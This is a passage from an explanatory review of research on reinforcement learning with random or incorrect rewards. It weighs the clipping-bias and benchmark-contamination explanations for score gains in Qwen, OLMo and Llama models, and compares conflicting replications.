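| End of pretraining (3,896 billion tokens) | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| Start of mid-training (5 billion tokens later) | not given | +26.8 |

Four of the eight runs accounted for most of the 26.8-point average gain, rising from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%. The effect also varied across twelve checkpoints from mid-training. The mean change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three of them. Given that instability and the harder test that Shao and colleagues used, it isn't surprising that they saw no gain from random rewards on the finished OLMo 2 model.

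Mao and colleagues then tested whether the difference came from the answers the models wrote or from the models themselves. They took the copies from the end of pretraining and the start of mid-training, and trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later copy, that copy gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. When the answers came from the earlier copy, the later copy gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. The 5 billion tokens of training between the two copies had changed how the model responded to the same answers and rewards.

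This supports the claim by Shao and colleagues that a model's earlier training determines what spurious rewards can do. It also suggests that code reasoning is only one example among several, since OLMo 2 7B wrote no code in their tests. The finished OLMo 2 models do not gain from random rewards on competition mathematics, but this is not true of all OLMo models. Mao and colleagues also saw large gains from random rewards in OLMo 3 7B, though these appeared later in mid-training than in OLMo 2. They saw only weak gains in SmolLM2 1.7B, a smaller open model.

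### Testing on more than one family

Shao and colleagues concluded from their results that researchers should test a proposed reward on several kinds of model. To show why, they applied two published methods, TTRL and one-shot training, to all ten of their models for 100 steps. Both methods consistently improved the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, failed to improve the others.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to TTRL and one-shot RL. Shao and colleagues did not search for good TTRL settings for each new model. Their one-shot runs reused a question chosen for a Qwen model and fell well short of the original method even on Qwen2.5-7B. Better settings or another question might have helped Llama and OLMo. Still, anyone who had tested the methods only on Qwen would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

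Lambert, who works at the institute that develops OLMo, wrote that he loves the Qwen models but finds them "messier to do science on". He thought researchers should repeat the experiments on more open models rather than focus on the oddities of one. He had already assumed that much of the small-scale work on RLVR was partly about formatting, and he saw the new results as support for the "elicitation theory", that training after pretraining mainly draws out abilities the model already has. He did not extend this to the largest AI companies, which were using far more computation for reinforcement learning and might be teaching models new behaviour. He also warned that in ordinary projects, a faulty answer checker may reinforce a model's existing habits much as a random reward does, and that the score can rise anyway.

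In their slides on the work, Shao and colleagues also recommended comparing new methods against spurious rewards. A method that beats only the untrained model may be doing no more than a random reward would.

Some later researchers did use such comparisons. *Reasoning or Memorization?* adopted the random and incorrect-label rewards, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) examined why spurious rewards can help. Mao and colleagues proposed random-reward training as a way to measure what a model could learn to do without being told which answers are right. But all three works are about spurious rewards, so they provide little evidence of whether researchers who propose new training methods now routinely include a random-reward run. In their revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues still warned against relying on "a single de facto choice" of model.

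Open alternatives to Qwen2.5-Math were much weaker at mathematics at the time of the original experiments, but this practical obstacle has since become smaller. *Olmo 3* reports that the new 7B Instruct model scores 87.3% on MATH, compared with 30.1% for its OLMo 2 predecessor. Wolfe, in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, also describes Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a version made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. The training data, code and intermediate checkpoints are public, so researchers who see a gain from random rewards on an Olmo 3 model can search its training data for the cause.

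## How can a random reward raise a score at all?

Gains from incorrect labels are easier to explain than gains from random rewards. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so training on them still rewards mostly correct reasoning. This cannot explain the gains from random rewards, which don't depend on what the model writes.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a question and eight of them happen to earn a reward. The eight rewarded answers then have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Suppose also that ten of the 16 answers use code. On average, five of those ten get +1 and five get −1, and the pushes towards and away from code cancel out. The same is true of correct answers. If most of the rewarded answers are correct, so are most of the penalised ones. In symbols, the advantage is independent of the text, so without clipping the expected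 update is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\rho_t]=\mathbb{E}[\hat A]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\rho_t]=0$$

Each update can still change the model even though the average update is zero. In one group, seven of the ten code answers may earn a reward, and the update then favours code. The next update may disfavour it. Over many updates, the model should drift without a preferred direction. An explanation of the gains therefore has to show either that the updates do have a preferred direction, or that random drift tends to end at a higher score.

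### The clipping argument

Shao and colleagues argue that clipping gives the updates a direction. Clipping can act only on the later of the eight updates from each batch. If a token's probability has risen by more than 20% by then, only the push from a negative advantage remains, and the net effect is downward. If it has fallen by more than 20%, the net effect is upward. The expected update becomes

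$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta J]=\mu\;\mathbb{E}\begin{cases}+\nabla_\theta\rho_t & \text{if }\rho_t<1-\epsilon_c\\ 0 & \text{if }1-\epsilon_c\le\rho_t\le1+\epsilon_c\\ -\nabla_\theta\rho_t & \text{if }\rho_t>1+\epsilon_c\end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is the probability of a positive advantage times its average size, or 0.5 in the example above.

These corrections pull tokens back towards their old probabilities, but they favour likely tokens because no probability can exceed 1. With a threshold of 0.2, a token with an old probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach. It is therefore never corrected downward, but it is still corrected upward if it falls below 0.68. A token with an old probability of 0.02 is corrected downward as soon as it passes 0.024. Shao et al. infer that training gradually concentrates the model's output on what it already tends to write. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B,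 that includes code reasoning, which often leads to correct answers.

The argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size. A token with probability 0.85 gets an extra push only if its probability drops below 0.68 within a single batch, which should be rare at such a low learning rate.

### Training without clipping

Shao and colleagues then removed clipping from random-reward training by switching it off in the code, enlarging the mini-batch to all 1,024 rollouts, or cutting each batch to eight questions. The last two changes leave only one update per batch, so clipping never applies. The MATH-500 score rose by about 21 points with clipping, but they found no reliable gain without it in up to 650 steps. With clipping, the model also wrote more code, and the average probability of the tokens in the training answers rose. That probability stayed roughly constant without clipping.

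The two batch-size tests make one-eighth as many updates per step, so 650 of their steps contain about as many updates as 81 ordinary steps. The main random-reward run had gained only 15.6 of its 21.4 points by step 150, so these tests may have stopped too early to show a slow gain.

Switching clipping off in the code keeps the usual number of updates. Results in these runs depended heavily on the random seed, with no meaningful improvement on average but high accuracy in some runs. Shao and colleagues suspect that noisy updates from groups of 16 responses sometimes strengthen a useful behavior by chance. Random rewards can therefore raise the score without clipping, and the dispute is about whether clipping makes such gains more reliable.

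### The same test with other algorithms

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in the blog post *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, used random rewards to compare training algorithms. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with four of them:

- RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward, and does not clip.
- REBEL fits the model's probabilities to differences in reward between pairs of answers.
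- PPO is an older algorithm that uses the same kind of clipping as GRPO.
- GRPO is the algorithm that Shao and colleagues used.

With RLOO and REBEL, the score stayed flat under random rewards and rose only under correct ones. PPO and GRPO could raise or lower the score considerably under random rewards. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

Oertell and colleagues also tested a problem without any language, a choice between two options with the same average reward. REINFORCE, the basic method behind these algorithms, did not drift towards either option, but GRPO drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start. Memorised answers and mathematical skill cannot explain that result, so it is good evidence that GRPO has a bias of the kind that Shao and colleagues describe. But a steady bias should move the same model in much the same direction each time, so chance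 probably also contributed to the opposite results from the two seeds.

### Is the clipping effect large enough?

*Exploration vs Exploitation* reports nearly the opposite of the original clipping result. Scores often rose without clipping and could fall with it, across several training runs with the same model, training questions, learning rate and clipping threshold as the original experiment. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. The paper calculates that the ordinary part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction, and concludes that clipping cannot provide a useful signal.

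The calculation is less conclusive than the experiments. The ordinary part of each update is noise that averages to zero. Accumulated noise grows with the square root of the number of updates, while a steady bias grows in proportion to that number. If the noise in each update were 17 times as large as the bias, the accumulated bias would equal the accumulated noise after 17², or 289, updates, and a 300-step run makes 2,400 updates. But the true ratio may be far above 17, and the bias may not always point the same way.

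The two groups agree that clipping makes the model more confident. Shao and colleagues measured a rise in token probabilities, and in *Exploration vs Exploitation* the model's entropy, which measures how varied its output is, fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. But scores could improve with or without clipping, so greater confidence does not seem to explain the gains.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* proposes instead that random rewards help models that are already strong at the task. If $n_c$ of $G$ answers are correct, a perfect reward gives the correct answers a total push of

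$$\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

before the division by the standard deviation. The paper shows that random rewards lose exactly this amount on average. With 8 of 16 answers correct the loss is 4, and with 12 correct it is 3, which the paper treats as an advantage for stronger models. However, losing the whole push leaves an average of zero in both cases. The loss is also 3 when only 4 answers are correct. The formula can help explain why the scores of strong models fluctuate less, but not why they rise.

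The experimental support comes from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained further on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. With random rewards and no clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. At around step 150, the updates became unstable and the score dropped sharply. The score also rose with clipping. So non-Qwen models can also improve on this test with random rewards. But the paper describes both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 as contaminated on MATH-500, so the result does not rule out memorisation.

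### Did Qwen remember the test?

*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that Qwen's training data included the test problems. To check for this, the researchers gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% |
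| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen's score fell to 2.0% on LiveMathBench, whose problems are newer than the model. This pattern is hard to explain unless Qwen had seen many of the older problems. The gains from spurious rewards fit the same pattern, appearing on AIME 2024 and largely vanishing on AIME 2025.

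The model's familiarity with the benchmark problems doesn't prove that random rewards raise its score by helping it recall the answers. To test this explanation, the researchers generated sets of 1,000 new arithmetic expressions, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 from each set and tested it on the other 300. Rewarding correct answers steadily raised the score, beyond the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and raised the score marginally at most, and these gains faded as the expressions grew from five steps to ten. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

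However, random rewards may have failed on these expressions because the task was too hard for the model, rather than because the expressions were newer than MATH-500. Many answers are long decimals, such as 6490.42220471333, and exact matches were so rare that the researchers gave partial credit for close answers in the correct-reward runs.

The contamination and clipping accounts are compatible. *Reasoning or Memorization?* uses the same derivation and the same 0.85 example to explain how training brings out memorised answers. Contamination makes those answers likely, and clipping then favours them. In the ten-step arithmetic problems, a typical token has a probability near 0.5, so clipping limits both increases and decreases in its probability and gives it no such advantage.

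### Looking for memorisation inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for where in the network this recall happens. They first measured perplexity, which is lower the more predictable a text is to a model. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect labels, its perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text of problem and answer. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Yan and colleagues interpret the split in Qwen as a shortcut from the problem to a stored answer.

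They then took problems that Qwen got wrong before training and right afterwards, and treated these as leaked. When they restored part of layers 18 to 20 in the trained model to its state before training, accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 problems fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on problems whose results had not changed stayed nearly the same. These layers evidently matter for the improvement, but the selection rule is circular, because a problem that the model learned to solve properly would also count as leaked. The rule was also meant to select problems the untrained model had failed, yet that model scored 78% on them, so it probably solved some of them inconsistently.

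A later test in the same paper gives a better idea of how much depends on the shortcut. Yan and colleagues trained a detector for signs of memorisation and weakened selected neurons only when it fired. The detector fired on 79 of 128 newly solved MATH-500 problems, and 19 of the 128 answers became wrong. It never fired on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. This supports a role for memorisation on MATH-500, but 109 of the new answers stayed correct. Some of those may depend on memorisation that the intervention missed, and others may come from better formatting or reasoning.

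### Gains on problems the model had not seen

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether random rewards can help on new problems, where contamination could not explain the gain. They used logic tasks as well as mathematics, and expected spurious rewards to help where a model already had a good chance of finding the answer in several attempts. One such task was Operation, from the reasoning benchmark KOR-Bench. Neither Qwen nor Llama could complete any of its truncated problems word for word.

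| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B on Operation | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.2% | 60.4% |
| Random | 53.6% | 69.2% |
| Format | 37.2% | 68.8% |
| Correct | 82.4% | 76.0% |

Qwen's gain of 26.4 points from random rewards is strong evidence that contamination isn't necessary. Llama's gain of 8.8 points is weaker evidence. Judging from the scores, the test seems to have had 250 problems, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points. The format reward also helped Llama almost as much, so Llama may only have learned to present its answers properly.

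On tasks where the models were weak, random rewards mostly did nothing or lowered scores. On BBH, a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks, Qwen's score fell from 45.2% to 32.7%. The SynLogic logic puzzles were an exception. Qwen's score on them rose from 1.5% to 10.2%, even though Wu and colleagues classed it as weak there.

Mao and colleagues also found the OLMo gains on newly generated problems. They conclude from their test with shared answers and rewards that a model's current accuracy is not enough to predict such gains. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, an OLMo 2 checkpoint's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, every measurement stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

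There were no questions for the model to learn to solve, but the instruction alone was apparently enough to make it produce something like a worked solution, and random updates sometimes made that behaviour more useful on real problems. Mao and colleagues use the term "reachability" for what a model can attain through a given kind of training. The term describes the differences between models well, but it doesn't explain why the average change is positive. Part of the reason may be that a model starting at 20% can rise by up to 80 points but fall by only 20, so random changes alone can produce a positive average.

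### Which of the conflicts are real?

Many of these studies differ in ways that could change the outcome.

| Study | Model | Training questions | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepScaleR | learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Oertell and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁷, smaller batches, answers of at most 1,024 tokens |
| *Exploration vs Exploitation* | mainly Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepScaleR | default prompt of a different training program |
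| *Reasoning or Memorization?* | mainly Qwen2.5-Math-7B | generated arithmetic expressions | partial credit in the correct-reward runs |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | DeepScaleR and logic puzzles | DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit |
| Mao and colleagues | mainly OLMo 2 7B checkpoints | generated school arithmetic | 500 steps |

Shao and colleagues and *Exploration vs Exploitation* report different results both with and without clipping, even though they trained the same model on the same questions with nearly the same settings. The prompt might explain the difference, since this model is very sensitive to it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* states that the original prompt did not ask for a boxed answer, but Shao and colleagues include that request in their default prompt, so it is unclear how far the prompts differed. The two studies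 also disagree about Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which improved with random rewards in the original study but did not make similar gains in the later one.

Oertell and colleagues changed too many settings for their mixed results on Qwen to count as a failed replication. The findings on contamination also conflict less than they seem to. Gains on Operation and on generated arithmetic show that random rewards can work without leaked problems, but leaked problems may still have mattered for Qwen on MATH-500. The best-supported explanation is that random updates can bring out behaviour the model already has, which on MATH-500 probably included recalling some memorised answers. It remains unclear whether clipping makes the improvement reliable.

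### How the authors changed their explanation

In their June 2025 abstract, Shao and colleagues wrote that the training "must somehow be surfacing useful reasoning representations learned during pretraining" and left the exact mechanism to future work. They already included the clipping derivation and the ablation in that version of the paper, but called the idea a conjecture and said other factors might contribute.

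In the February 2026 abstract, Shao and colleagues explain the gain by clipping bias. They now write that they "show" the bias exists and that it "can amplify" behaviour learned in pretraining. The derivation and the two-option experiment support that wording, but the ablations conflict, so it is unclear how much of the 21.4-point gain comes from clipping. The new abstract does not mention contamination.

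The 2026 version of "Spurious Rewards" also describes the gains differently. Both versions of the abstract begin by saying that RLVR with spurious rewards can "elicit strong mathematical reasoning" in certain models, but the 2026 abstract ends with a warning that large gains on Qwen can come from random rewards that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The two statements are compatible if the model could already do the reasoning and training only made it do so more often.
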